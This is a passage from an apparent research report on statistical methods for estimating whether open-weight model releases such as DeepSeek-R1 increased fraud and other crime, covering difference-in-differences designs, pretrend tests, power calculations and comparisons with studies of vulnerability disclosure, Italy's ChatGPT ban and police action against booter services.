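**Harms the model doesn't help with**, such as pickpocketing, are the easiest controls to find. They can remove the effects of the economy or of a change in how the police record crime, but not the effects of closed models, which don't help pickpockets either. Comparing phishing with pickpocketing therefore estimates the effect of all the AI that became available around the release. These crimes may also follow different trends from the harms being studied. In the Medicare study, about 15% of hospitals were unaffected, but they treated groups such as children and psychiatric patients, so Callaway and colleagues doubt that they were a fair comparison for the rest.

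**Places where closed services are unavailable** are more exposed to open-weight releases, so they shouldn't be used as controls. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China, for example, so a strong open-weight model adds more to what offenders can do there than in a country where they can already use ChatGPT. If crime in such places rose faster after R1 than it did elsewhere, o3-mini would be an unlikely explanation. However, people get around regional blocks, and China has closed models of its own. The bigger problem is that fraud crosses borders. Complaints show where the victim lives, and a fraudster in a country without ChatGPT may well target Americans. This comparison therefore needs crimes committed mostly by local offenders.

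**Languages** avoid part of that problem, because a scam message itself shows what language it's in, and one email filter can record several languages under the same rules. Suppose a new model is the first open-weight model to write fluent Swahili. A researcher could compare Swahili scams with English ones, which earlier open models could already write. But if closed models became fluent in Swahili in the same months, the comparison can't separate their effect from the open model's. The comparison works best where closed models became fluent at least a year earlier and their effect has levelled off. Offenders can also write in English and run the text through a translation program, which makes the two groups more alike than they seem.

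Tasks that closed services reliably block belong in the exposed group because they offer the best chance of isolating the effect of open weights. The controls are tasks that closed services allow, such as writing a polite request for payment, which looks the same whether a supplier or a fraudster sends it. If the blocks hold, better closed models can't increase the crimes that depend on blocked tasks, so o3-mini can't have caused a rise in those crimes after R1's release.

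Closed models can still increase the control crimes. Suppose R1's weights add 20 cases to the crimes that need blocked tasks, and o3-mini adds 20 to those that need only permitted ones. Both groups rise by 20, so the study finds no effect. A positive result from this design is therefore hard to attribute to closed models, but a result of zero is only weak evidence that open weights caused no harm.

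The comparison depends on how reliably closed services block misuse. Their blocks held up fairly well in tests on fraud tasks but did little to stop the hacker whom Uren describes. Sexual images of real people are probably the best harm to study, because closed services restrict them. R1 produces only text, so the study would have to use the release of an image model instead.

### Adding a third comparison

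A triple difference subtracts one difference-in-differences from another. It suits treatments that reach only people who meet two conditions. Here, those people could be offenders who commit a type of crime the model helps with and who live in a country where they can easily rent computers powerful enough to run it.

| | Crimes the model helps with | Other crimes | Difference between the changes |
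|---|---|---|---|
| Country with plenty of suitable computers | 100 to 150 | 80 to 100 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| Country with very few | 60 to 84 | 50 to 62 | 24 − 12 = 12 |

In the second country hardly anyone can run the model, but the crimes it helps with rose by 12 more than other crimes did. Closed models are a likely reason. If they had the same effect in the first country, only 18 of the 30 there came from the release.

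This design can still work if closed models affect some crimes more than others. It assumes only that, without the release, the gap between the two kinds of crime would have widened by the same amount in both countries. *Improving causal inference in interrupted time series analysis* (2026) states this condition as a requirement that both comparisons have the same bias.

It is doubtful that closed models had the same effect in both countries, because people in the richer country can more easily afford both powerful computers and subscriptions to closed services. If closed models widened the gap by 20 cases in the richer country and by 12 in the poorer one, they account for 8 of the estimated 18 cases, and the release added only 10. Choosing a second country without closed services would make this worse, because the comparison would then remove none of the closed models' effect.

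The release may also affect the second country, through smaller versions of the model or through offenders abroad. If it does, the 18 is again only a difference between two effects. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) treats such a difference as a separate quantity with its own assumptions. *Three's a crowd* (2026) deals with spillovers by adding a separate group that neither they nor the treatment reach, but it is hard to think of such a group after a worldwide release.

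Real countries also differ in income, policing and much else, so a researcher will want to adjust for those differences. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna show that subtracting one adjusted estimate from another is generally invalid, because each averages over a different mix of cases. When they applied their method to a study of China's carbon trading scheme, the estimated effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

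### Pooling several releases

One release gives only one before-and-after comparison per harm. Combining many releases in a single regression provides more comparisons, but doing it carelessly can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

Suppose one release starts to increase image abuse in month 4, and another starts to increase hacking in month 7. Each effect grows by 10 cases a month as more people adopt each model, and nothing else changes. The table gives the average number of additional cases per month.

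| | Months 1–3 | Months 4–6 | Months 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image abuse | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Hacking | 0 | 0 | 20 |

In months 4 to 6, hacking is a good control for image abuse, and the comparison correctly gives an effect of 20 cases a month. In months 7 to 9, image abuse becomes the control for hacking. Hacking rises by 20 but image abuse rises by 30, so the comparison gives −10, as if the second release had reduced hacking. A standard pooled regression weights the two results equally here and estimates an effect of 5 cases a month, while the true average over all the affected months is 30.

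*Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing* (Goodman-Bacon, 2021) proved that the standard regression is a weighted average of such two-group comparisons. Its result therefore has a causal meaning only if trends are parallel and effects stay constant over time. The effects of open-weight models probably change over time, since people take months or years to adopt them.

The remedy is to use only groups that no release has affected yet as controls, and to report the effect separately for each month since the release. In a plain-language guide, *So You've Been Told to Do My Difference-in-Differences Thing* (2019), Goodman-Bacon points out that the follow-up then ends when the controls are themselves affected, and that the last group to be affected has no controls at all. Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna found that in a triple difference, even pooling all the groups that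 are still unaffected can bias the result.

*Event-Studies with a Continuous Treatment*, by Callaway and colleagues, shows what the method can do with suitable data. It estimates how fracking affected employment, using the fact that drilling began in different years in different rock formations and that some counties had far more promising geology than others. Employment had followed parallel trends for 11 years before drilling began. Four years after, it was about 7% higher in the most promising counties. The less promising counties gained about 2%, starting only in the third year.

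Open-weight models are released everywhere at once, so start dates can vary by harm but not by county. A harm's start date is when a model first becomes good enough to help with it. Since a new model usually helps with everything its predecessors did, each release leaves fewer comparable, unaffected harms to use as controls.

### Habibi's study of LLaMA

*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) applies difference-in-differences to Meta's release of LLaMA in February 2023. It measures research activity rather than harm, so it can't show whether LLaMA was dangerous, but it is still a useful test of the method.

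Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, counted contributions (mostly code changes) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The exposed group was about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for research papers about language models. The controls were about 4,800 contributors to 20 popular projects outside AI, such as the Godot game engine and the Go programming language. Habibi rejected other AI researchers as controls because language models affected them too, and left out Meta's employees.

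The data cover 21 weeks, and the outcome is the percentage change in each person's contributions from their own average before the release. The exposed group's contributions were already trending somewhat differently from the controls' before LLaMA came out. The exposed group's contributions dropped in the week after the announcement, perhaps because researchers were trying out the model, then climbed for several weeks and levelled off. The main estimates leave out the week of the drop.

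| Analysis | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| All researchers, weekly data | 120% |
| Same, allowing each group its own straight-line trend | 134% |
| Academic researchers only | 135% |
| Industry researchers only | 89% |
| Contributions to public projects only | 37% |
| Daily data ending before GPT-4 | 34% |
| Same, allowing each group its own straight-line trend | 62% |

Habibi summarises the results as an increase of 40 to 140%. The earlier trend probably doesn't explain the increase, because allowing for that trend made the estimates larger. A method that also allows for curved trends gave 111%.

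The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Going from one contribution every five weeks to one a week is a 400% increase, the same as going from 10 a week to 50. In raw counts, the increase was only 0.78 contributions per person per week. A Poisson regression, which suits counts, gives 1.133. This appears to be a ratio, which would mean contributions rose by about 13%.

The choice of researchers may also have inflated the estimates. Habibi collected the papers in January 2024 and doesn't mention excluding those published after LLaMA's release. Someone who published a paper on language models in autumn 2023 was quite likely writing code for it that spring. If many such people are in the exposed group, its activity would have risen even without the release. A harm study has to avoid this problem by choosing its groups with information from before the release.

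Habibi was aware of the problem of rival releases and ended the daily analysis on 13 March 2023, 17 days after LLaMA's announcement on 24 February and the day before OpenAI released GPT-4. But that window includes 1 March, when OpenAI launched the ChatGPT API, which let programmers build the model behind ChatGPT into their own software.

Leaving out the first week, 24 February to 2 March, doesn't separate LLaMA's effect from the API's. The only days with LLaMA but without the API were 24 to 28 February, and the analysis drops them all. The API was available on every remaining day, 3 to 13 March. Monthly data can't distinguish R1's effect from o3-mini's for the same reason. The control group doesn't isolate LLaMA's effect either, because the API surely mattered more to language-model researchers than to people working on a game engine.

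Habibi's daily estimates show no significant jump after GPT-4 came out, which favours LLaMA as the explanation because this group didn't respond visibly to every major closed release. Habibi admits that causal claims are difficult in such a busy period, particularly without data on who used LLaMA, and aims only to show that an open release can stimulate research. The results make that plausible, but the API remains a serious alternative explanation.

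### A specification for a harm study

Here is how a study of DeepSeek-R1 and fraud could apply these lessons.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Target effect | Additional frauds against people and businesses in the United States from February to July 2025, compared with a world where DeepSeek offered R1 only as a hosted service |
| Data | Individual complaints from January 2022 onwards, with the type of fraud, the date it happened and the date of the report |
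| Exposed group | The third of fraud types for which R1's weights add most to the other tools available |
| Less exposed group | The third for which they add least |
| Baseline | January 2022 to October 2024 |
| Months left out | November 2024 to January 2025 |
| Comparison | Percentage change in the exposed group relative to the less exposed one |

The data would have to come from an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, because public yearly totals are too coarse. The researcher would count only complaints that arrived within six months of each fraud, so that every fraud has the same amount of time to be reported. The count would include every fraud of a given type, whether or not anyone suspects AI.

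Grouping the frauds takes the most work. Testers list the tasks that each type of fraud requires, such as writing messages or building a fake website. They try these tasks on R1's weights with the safeguards removed, on older open-weight models, and on closed services, including o3-mini and DeepSeek's own website. A refusal counts as a failure unless an ordinary offender could get around it. If the weights complete 60% of the tasks for one type of fraud and the best alternative completes 40%, that fraud's exposure is 20 points. If a closed service also completes 60%, the exposure is zero. The testers must use the versions that existed in early 2025 and finish before they see the fraud data.

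The gap between November and January keeps early reactions to DeepSeek's preview out of the baseline. The data also cover February to July three times before the release, so the researcher can adjust for seasonal patterns that differ between fraud types.

The regression is the percentage version of the four-number calculation:

log(expected Yₛₜ) = αₛ + τₜ + δEₛPₜ

- Yₛₜ is the number of frauds of type s in month t.
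- αₛ is the usual level of that type.
- τₜ is whatever changed for all types in that month.
- Eₛ equals 1 for the exposed types and 0 for the less exposed ones.
- Pₜ equals 1 from February 2025 and 0 during the baseline.
- δ is the effect. A value of 0.18 means that exposed frauds rose about 20% more than the others.

A second version replaces δ with a separate estimate for every month. It shows whether the two groups followed similar trends before the release and whether the effect built up gradually afterwards. Before looking at the 2025 data, the researcher should publish all these choices and a plan for testing how much the groups' trends could differ before the result disappears.

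If the weights also helped with the less exposed frauds, δ underestimates R1's effect. By the summer, δ also includes the effects of rival open models, so the first two or three months give the best estimate of R1's effect alone.

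## Testing the estimate and its power to detect harm

Suppose the study of DeepSeek-R1 and fraud gives δ = 0.18, a relative rise of about 20% in the exposed frauds. R1's weights could have caused the rise, but so could trends that were already diverging, another event that spring, or chance.

### Trends before the release

The researcher first checks the version of the regression with a separate estimate for every month. The estimates for January 2022 to October 2024, before the release, should scatter around zero. If they climb steadily from −0.15 to 0, exposed frauds were already growing faster than the others, and much of the 0.18 estimate is probably that trend continuing.

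*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) describes a failure of this kind. Unemployment risk in the occupations most exposed to language models was already rising before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it didn't keep rising from 2023 to 2025. A study that assumes the change began with ChatGPT's launch, and ignores the interest-rate rises that began eight months earlier, still finds a large effect of AI.

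Passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it. *Pretest with Caution* (Roth, 2022) found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted such estimates, and re-analysed the 12 with suitable data. For each one, Roth calculated how steep a difference in trends would have to be for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time. A trend that steep would often bias the result by about as much as the effect the paper reported. In the most extreme case, with a trend that the test would detect half the time, a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

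For example, suppose exposed frauds outgrow the others by 10% every half-year, R1 has no effect, and each half-yearly comparison has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Before the release, this extra growth is two standard errors from zero, so the test detects it about half the time. It continues after the release, and about half the time it looks like a significant effect of R1. A sound test would produce that false positive only 5% of the time.

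Discarding the studies that fail the test can increase the bias in those that remain. Suppose exposed frauds outnumber control frauds by 20 in one period, 30 in the next and 40 in the period after the release. The release did nothing, but a simple comparison of the last two periods gives an effect of 10. If chance lowers the middle figure to 24, the gap grows by only 4 before the release, which may well pass the test, and by 16 after it. Both comparisons use the last period before the release, so the same fluctuation hides the existing trend and inflates the estimated effect. In the papers that Roth re-analysed, this selection could increase the bias in the average effect by up to 48%.

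A longer baseline makes diverging trends easier to detect, according to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog. But old data help little if only recent conditions matter, and most of 2022 predates ChatGPT. A gap that grows exponentially is also hard to detect, because it is small before the release and large afterwards. A study should therefore state how steep a trend its test could have detected, which none of the 12 papers Roth reviewed did.

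### Placebo dates, unaffected outcomes and other windows

A placebo test repeats the analysis where no effect should appear. The researcher might pretend that R1 came out a year early and compare February to July 2024 with the months before. An estimate close to 0.18 would be a bad sign, since R1 didn't exist yet.

Other model releases make it hard to choose a placebo date. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B all came out between May and July 2024, and a placebo date in February 2023 would be followed within three weeks by LLaMA, the ChatGPT API and GPT-4. An effect at a placebo date near these releases might mean that the two groups of frauds are badly matched, or that one of the releases increased the exposed frauds. February 2022 is cleaner, but leaves only one month of baseline data. A short window in the middle of 2022 is another option, but it would show how the two groups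 behaved before criminals had ChatGPT.

The release dates of closed models are still useful for checking the groups. If the gap between exposed and less exposed frauds widens right after GPT-4o's release, closed models probably affect the two groups differently, and o3-mini could account for part of the 0.18.

The researcher can also keep the real date and look at an outcome that R1 couldn't affect but that the same agency records in the same way, such as the theft of cheques from letterboxes. If these thefts also rise by 15% relative to the less exposed frauds, something else changed, perhaps how the agency handles complaints. A better check for the influence of o3-mini is a fraud that o3-mini makes easier and to which R1's weights add nothing.

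Finally, the researcher varies the window by starting the baseline in 2023, ending the follow-up in April, or leaving out one month at a time. The estimate can change with the window because people adopt models slowly and rivals catch up. But if it drops from 0.18 to 0.03 when March is left out, a single wave of complaints probably produced the original estimate.

*Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime* (Luu and Samuel, 2025) would benefit from these checks. It fitted interrupted time series to two public databases, with a break at ChatGPT's release. Weekly reports of malicious internet addresses jumped by 1.12 million, about 24% above the earlier trend, and weekly reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by 722, or about 76%. As robustness checks, the paper used a second kind of time-series model and, for the scams, controlled for the price of Bitcoin. Neither moves the break date or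 examines an outcome that ChatGPT couldn't affect.

Such large immediate jumps are hard to believe because other groups took months or years to adopt language models. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also collapsed earlier that November, which could have prompted both scams and complaints. Testing for a placebo break at the start of the month would help show whether the rise began before ChatGPT.

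### How far the trends would have to diverge

No test can establish that trends would have stayed parallel. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) shows how to calculate how badly that assumption would have to fail before the result disappears. Let D be the largest change in the gap between the two groups from one period to the next before the release. The researcher assumes that, without the release, the gap would not have changed by more than M × D from one period to the next afterward, and tries different values of M to see when the result disappears.

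If the first-period estimate is 0.18 and D is 0.05, the possible effects are as follows, ignoring sampling error.

| M | Effect in logs | Effect in percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0.18 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.13 to 0.23 | 14% to 26% |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.28 | 8% to 32% |
| 3.6 | 0 to 0.36 | 0% to 43% |

The effect reaches zero at the breakdown value, M = 0.18 / 0.05 = 3.6. A sceptic would have to argue that the groups diverged more than 3.6 times as much after the release as they ever had between adjacent periods before it.

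Divergences can accumulate, so the result is more fragile in later periods. If the estimate stays at 0.18, the breakdown value is 1.8 in the second period and 1.2 in the third. This is a problem for studying open-weight models, because their effects probably build up slowly and are largest when the bounds are widest.

Sampling error lowers the breakdown value further, and the method's software, *HonestDiD*, includes it in the calculation. In the software's worked example, the expansion of Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes, the first-year effect on insurance coverage stays significant until M is about 2. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which uses data from Google and Reddit to study an AI product, reports much lower breakdown values of 0.30 for daily comments and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. Its results therefore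 lose significance if the later divergence is only about a third to a half as large as the largest earlier one.

Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are similar numbers of periods before and after. For R1, that may be too low. If nothing in the baseline disrupted fraud as much as a free closed reasoning model could, the two groups' past divergences don't show how far o3-mini might have moved them apart. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) extends the method so that researchers can give some earlier periods more weight than others, and a study of R1 could weight 2024 more heavily than the months before ChatGPT.

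A different bound, which limits how much the slope of the divergence can change from one period to the next, suits trends that drift steadily. If exposed frauds had been gaining 0.03 on the others in every period, extending that trend leaves a first-period effect of 0.15. Letting the slope change by up to 0.02 gives a range of 0.13 to 0.17. For R1, the bound based on M is probably the better choice because new closed models are sudden shocks.

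### Standard errors that are too small

Fraud counts in neighbouring months tend to be similar, because gangs and scams persist. This is called serial correlation, and a formula that assumes the months are independent will understate the standard error. If half of each month's deviation from normal carries over into the next, 36 months contain about as much information as 12 independent ones, and the true standard error is about 1.7 times the one the formula gives.

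In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?* (2004), Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan measured the problem by estimating the effects of made-up laws. They used 21 years of data on women's wages in the 50 US states and randomly chose 25 states and a starting year for each law. A sound test would find a significant effect about 5% of the time, but the usual method found one in up to 45% of trials. Of 65 published studies that were open to the problem, only five had tried to correct for it.

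One remedy is to average each group's data into one figure before the law and one after it. This reduced false positives to about 5%, even with 10 states. But it detected a true 2% rise in wages only 16% of the time with 50 states and 6.5% of the time with 10, barely above the false positive rate.

When few groups are exposed, a standard test can also find effects that don't exist. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated comparisons with 100 control groups and no true effect. A test at the 5% level should find an effect in about 5% of such comparisons, but a standard one found an effect in 84% of them with one exposed group and 15% with five. A regression fits a single exposed group perfectly, so it can't estimate how much that group varies by chance. Adding control groups doesn't help this test, because the missing information is about the exposed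 group.

A permutation test avoids estimating the standard error. Suppose 3 of 12 fraud types are highly exposed. There are 220 ways to pick 3 types out of 12, and the researcher calculates the estimate for each, as if those 3 were the highly exposed ones. If 4 of the 220 choices, including the real one, give an estimate at least as far from zero as the real one, the p-value is 4/220, or about 2%. Each type's months stay in order, so serial correlation affects all 220 estimates. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes the p-value as exact under the hypothesis that the treatment affected no group. Bertrand and colleagues found that a test of this kind works well regardless of sample size.

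The test still needs enough groups to produce a small p-value. With 2 exposed types out of 6, there are only 15 ways to choose the exposed pair, so the p-value can't fall below about 7%, however large the effect. With one exposed type, a result at the 5% level requires at least about 20 controls, according to Alvarez and colleagues. The test also assumes that chance affects all types alike. Rare frauds fluctuate more in percentage terms than common ones, so if the exposed types are rare, the test will produce too many false positives.

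### The smallest effect a study would usually find

Before collecting data, a researcher can work out whether the study could detect a plausible amount of harm. Let a, b, c and d be the total numbers of exposed and control frauds before and after the release. If the frauds are independent events, the standard error of the log effect is approximately

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

With 100 frauds in each of the four cells, the standard error is √0.04, or 0.2. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For estimates to reach that threshold 80% of the time, the usual benchmark, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 standard errors, or 0.56 in logs, which is a rise of 75%.

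Assuming that frauds are independent is usually too optimistic. If frauds come in batches of four, each from one gang, 400 frauds are only 100 independent events. The variance is then four times as large as the formula gives, and the standard error is twice as large.

| Frauds in each cell | Standard error | Minimum detectable rise | Standard error with four times the variance | Minimum detectable rise |
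|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 75% | 0.40 | 206% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 32% | 0.20 | 75% |
| 2,500 | 0.04 | 12% | 0.08 | 25% |

Real data can be much noisier than in the last two columns, so even huge counts don't guarantee a precise estimate. Luu and Samuel's database of malicious addresses recorded over 4 million reports in a typical week. If the reports were independent, chance would move a weekly total by about 2,000. The estimated jump had a standard error of 249,000, even though it drew on 95 weeks of data.

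The smallest cell limits the whole study. With 25 frauds in one cell and 10,000 in each of the others, the standard error is still 0.2. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, found 286 mentions in a category of AI techniques, of which 58 came before ChatGPT's release and 228 after. Even with an unlimited control group and independent mentions, those counts could reliably reveal only a change of about 51% or more. Dividing the 228 later mentions around an open-weight release would leave still smaller cells. (And the mentions are talk about techniques, not frauds.)

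In the earlier example, a release raised fraud from 300 to 320 cases a month for three months, until a rival caught up. Suppose a study compares those three months with the three before, using a control group of the same size. Each group has around 900 cases in each period, so the minimum detectable rise is about 21%, while the true rise is 6.7%. The study would find a significant increase only about one time in six, and the estimate would then be at least 14%, more than twice the true rise. If a small study reports a striking effect, its estimate is probably too high, even if the release did cause harm.

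### Reporting a null result

Suppose the estimate is 0.02 with a standard error of 0.1. Reporting "no significant effect" would be accurate but nearly useless, because the 95% range runs from −0.176 to 0.216, or from a 16% fall to a 24% rise. If the researcher expected 400 exposed frauds without the release, there could have been up to 96 more. With a standard error of 0.04, the same estimate would give a range from a 6% fall to a 10% rise. An official who regards a 15% rise as serious could take some reassurance only from the second study, because its range excludes a rise that large.

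After the study, the researcher should quote this range rather than the minimum detectable effect. With a standard error of 0.1, the minimum detectable rise was 32%, but the estimate was close enough to zero to rule out rises above 24%.

The range should also allow for the possibility that the groups would have diverged without the release. If they could have diverged by 0.05, the wider of the two ranges grows to roughly −20% to +30%. Even this range can't exclude harm that the weights added equally to both groups.

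### Fixing the choices before the release

A researcher with three harm series, three windows and two ways of grouping frauds can run 18 analyses. If the release had no effect and the analyses were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. When the analyses use overlapping data, that chance is lower but still far above 5%. Someone who wants to show that a release was harmless can also choose among analyses, and can pick a series too small to reveal an effect.

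The researcher should therefore define the outcome, window and groups in a plan published before the release, with a date that others can check. Developers often give enough notice for this, as DeepSeek did with R1 and Moonshot AI with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The researcher can't test the weights until they are released, so the plan must also specify which tests will sort frauds into groups and set a deadline for finishing those tests before the harm data arrive.

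The plan should also state how large a rise would matter, which placebo results would make the researcher abandon the estimate, and when the data will be complete enough to analyse, given reporting delays. The researcher should commit to publishing the result even if it is null.

It is too late to publish a plan before R1's release. Publishing one before seeing the complaint records still helps, but anyone who followed the news in 2025 may already have an idea of which frauds rose. Grouping the frauds by the results of tests on the model reduces that problem.

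## Using evidence other than the release date

A study of DeepSeek-R1 has to compare types of fraud with each other, because offenders everywhere could download the weights on the same day. Researchers who study software flaws, national bans and police raids have been able to use unaffected groups for comparison, because each of these affected only some products, countries or criminals.

### Software flaws that become public one at a time

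Someone who finds a security flaw in a program must decide whether to publish it, much as a model developer must decide whether to release a model's weights. Publishing the flaw tells defenders what to repair and attackers what to exploit, and it can't be undone. But because each disclosure concerns a single flaw, attacks on flaws that are still secret suggest what would have happened without publication.

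For *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang picked 328 flaws at random from a public database. They used 14 honeypots, which were decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attacks on these flaws in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Flaws that were still secret at the time served as controls.

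The researchers concluded that publishing a flaw adds 0.74 attacks per machine per day. That figure appears to rest on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the change is listed in the paper's table as a rise of 1.96. Recalculating from the averages in the same table gives about 0.27. That increase comes entirely from a drop in the control group, from 2.38 attacks a day in the first period to 0.11 in the second. The 2.38 had a standard error of 2.22, so the drop could easily be chance.

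The paper's design was sound, but it had too little data for that design. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a burst against one flaw could move a whole average. The estimated effect of a patch (a repair from the software maker) is also unstable. Patching a published flaw is associated with 0.17 more attacks a day in one of the paper's regressions, but with about 31 fewer in another that allows for the time since publication and repair.

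*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013) uses far more data: 2.4 billion security alerts from 960 firms in 2006 and 2007, covering 1,201 flaws. It compares flaws that finders announced immediately on a public mailing list with flaws they reported to a body such as CERT, which warns the software maker first and informs the public once a patch exists or after a fixed period, typically 45 to 180 days.

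Attacks on the immediately disclosed flaws spread about 12 days sooner, and a firm's risk of a first attack on any given day was 64% higher. The paper gives this increase as 49.7%, but that is the raw coefficient, 0.497, which is on a log scale. The total number of attacks was about 3% lower. In the later journal version, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), the attacks come earlier but the total doesn't change. In an LSE blog post, the two researchers add that the attacks also end sooner, which they take as a sign that defenders respond faster too.

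Suppose attackers would have used a flaw for 100 attacks in months three and four, but early disclosure moves those attacks to months one and two. A study would find 100 extra attacks if it ended after two months, but none if it ended after four. Some of the harm that follows an open-weight release could likewise have happened later anyway, so a short study could overstate how much harm the release caused.

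The study has its own weaknesses. People who find flaws choose how to disclose them, and they may go public when a flaw looks urgent or the software maker ignores them. Ransbotham and Mitra adjusted for the type of flaw and how hard it was to exploit, but they couldn't adjust for the finder's reasons. They also classed a flaw as immediately disclosed if it ever appeared on a public forum, even if CERT had heard of it first, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they were. Their alerts record attempted attacks on firms that paid for protection, and attackers may have moved on to firms that didn't.

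The 1,201 disclosures happened on different dates, which allowed many comparisons. But a strong open-weight model arrives perhaps every month or two, and each one helps with many crimes at once.

### A country that lost ChatGPT for four weeks

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until late April. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses the loss and return of access to compare programmers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, where ChatGPT stayed available, before, during and after the ban. This kind of comparison isn't possible for models whose weights have been published.

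The best-documented study of the ban shows how fragile such results can be. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data on over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. They reported within three weeks that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by around 50% in the first two working days. The 50% came from one measure, whether a programmer put out a new version of some software that day, and only from users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their daily chance of doing so fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a typical level of 2.4%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change.

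A year later, the same economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the controls, and compares four working days before the ban with four after it. It no longer finds a significant effect on overall output. People with newer accounts became slightly more productive without ChatGPT. Their chance of doing productive work on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points from about 23%, though this is not significant after correcting for the number of tests. The share of their code that project owners accepted also rose, and that increase remains significant after the correction. Experienced users may have resolved fewer reported problems.

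The later paper is more careful, and its placebo tests on the previous week and the week before Easter 2022 found little effect. But the same researchers, studying the same event, first reported a collapse in output and then a small gain for beginners. An official who acted on the first version would have relied on one of several outcomes.

People in Italy could also get around the ban on ChatGPT. On the first working day of the ban, searches for VPNs, which disguise a user's location, jumped in Italy relative to the rest of the European Union. Use of hidden entry points to the anonymity network Tor was about 9% higher over the week. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, kept working throughout. The estimates therefore measure the effect of partly losing access to one service.

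In principle, a fall in fraud by Italian offenders relative to French ones during Italy's four-week ban would show how much the closed model had been contributing. A study of open-weight models needs to subtract that contribution. But four weeks is very short, many people who defraud Italians live elsewhere, and criminals are probably quicker than most people to use a VPN. Losing a familiar tool also disrupts work at once, whereas the effects of a new one build up slowly.

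### Police action against attack services

Booters are websites that, for a few dollars, flood a chosen target with traffic until it drops offline. Many victims of these denial-of-service attacks are people playing online games. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues measured what happened when police and others acted against these services. Their main data were weekly counts of attacks, grouped by the victim's country, from honeypots that attackers unknowingly used to relay traffic. They fitted a trend and seasonal pattern to the counts from June 2016 to April 2019 and found five significant dips.

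| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attack network, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 booter domains, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

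The researchers found the dips first and then matched them to events, rather than fixing the dates in advance. Their timeline has 13 events in under three years, so any single dip might match one by luck, but it is much harder to explain five out of five that way. Differences between countries also suggest that the events affected the number of attacks. After the Webstresser arrests, attacks fell significantly in the United States, France and Germany but not in Russia, where offenders have less reason to fear extradition. In the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, attacks more than doubled, apparently in revenge.

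Their best comparison involves advertising. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid Google to show a warning to people in the UK who searched for booters. Attacks on UK targets had been climbing through 2017 with a slope of 3.2, and during the campaign the slope was −0.1. In the United States, where nobody saw the adverts, it went from 5.3 to 6.8. Difference-in-differences puts the effect on the slope at −4.8:

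(−0.1 − 3.2) − (6.8 − 5.3) = −4.8

If the UK's slope would instead have grown by the same percentage as the US slope, the effect is about −4.2. The effect is large under either assumption, but a comparison with only one treated country can't rule out another cause specific to the UK.

From March 2019, the booters' own published counts were rising again while the honeypot series stayed fairly flat. Collier and colleagues believe the trade was shifting to attacks sent directly from hijacked computers, which the honeypots can't detect. Anyone relying on the honeypot series alone would have thought the FBI's success lasted longer than it did.

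These studies had weekly data that was recorded automatically, a tool that could disappear overnight, and victims in countries that each intervention affected to different degrees. For a worldwide model release, only the weekly data is available, and only for some harms. Police could shut down a criminal chatbot that runs on open weights, and a researcher could measure what followed. But that would estimate the effect of the chatbot rather than the model, because the chatbot's customers and operators could still download the model.

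### What tracing a crime to a model proves

Investigators can sometimes establish which tool an offender used, but counting such cases overstates the tool's effect if offenders could have switched to another. In December 2022, for example, the FBI seized the websites of the 48 largest booters, about half of all those operating. If customers had been unable to switch, the seizures would have prevented every attack those sites would have carried out. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Aftermath* that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40%, and for six weeks at most. Over half of the seized booters came back, typically within a day. About a quarter of the internet addresses that visited the seized sites had tried more than one of them, so many customers already knew of alternatives. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect.

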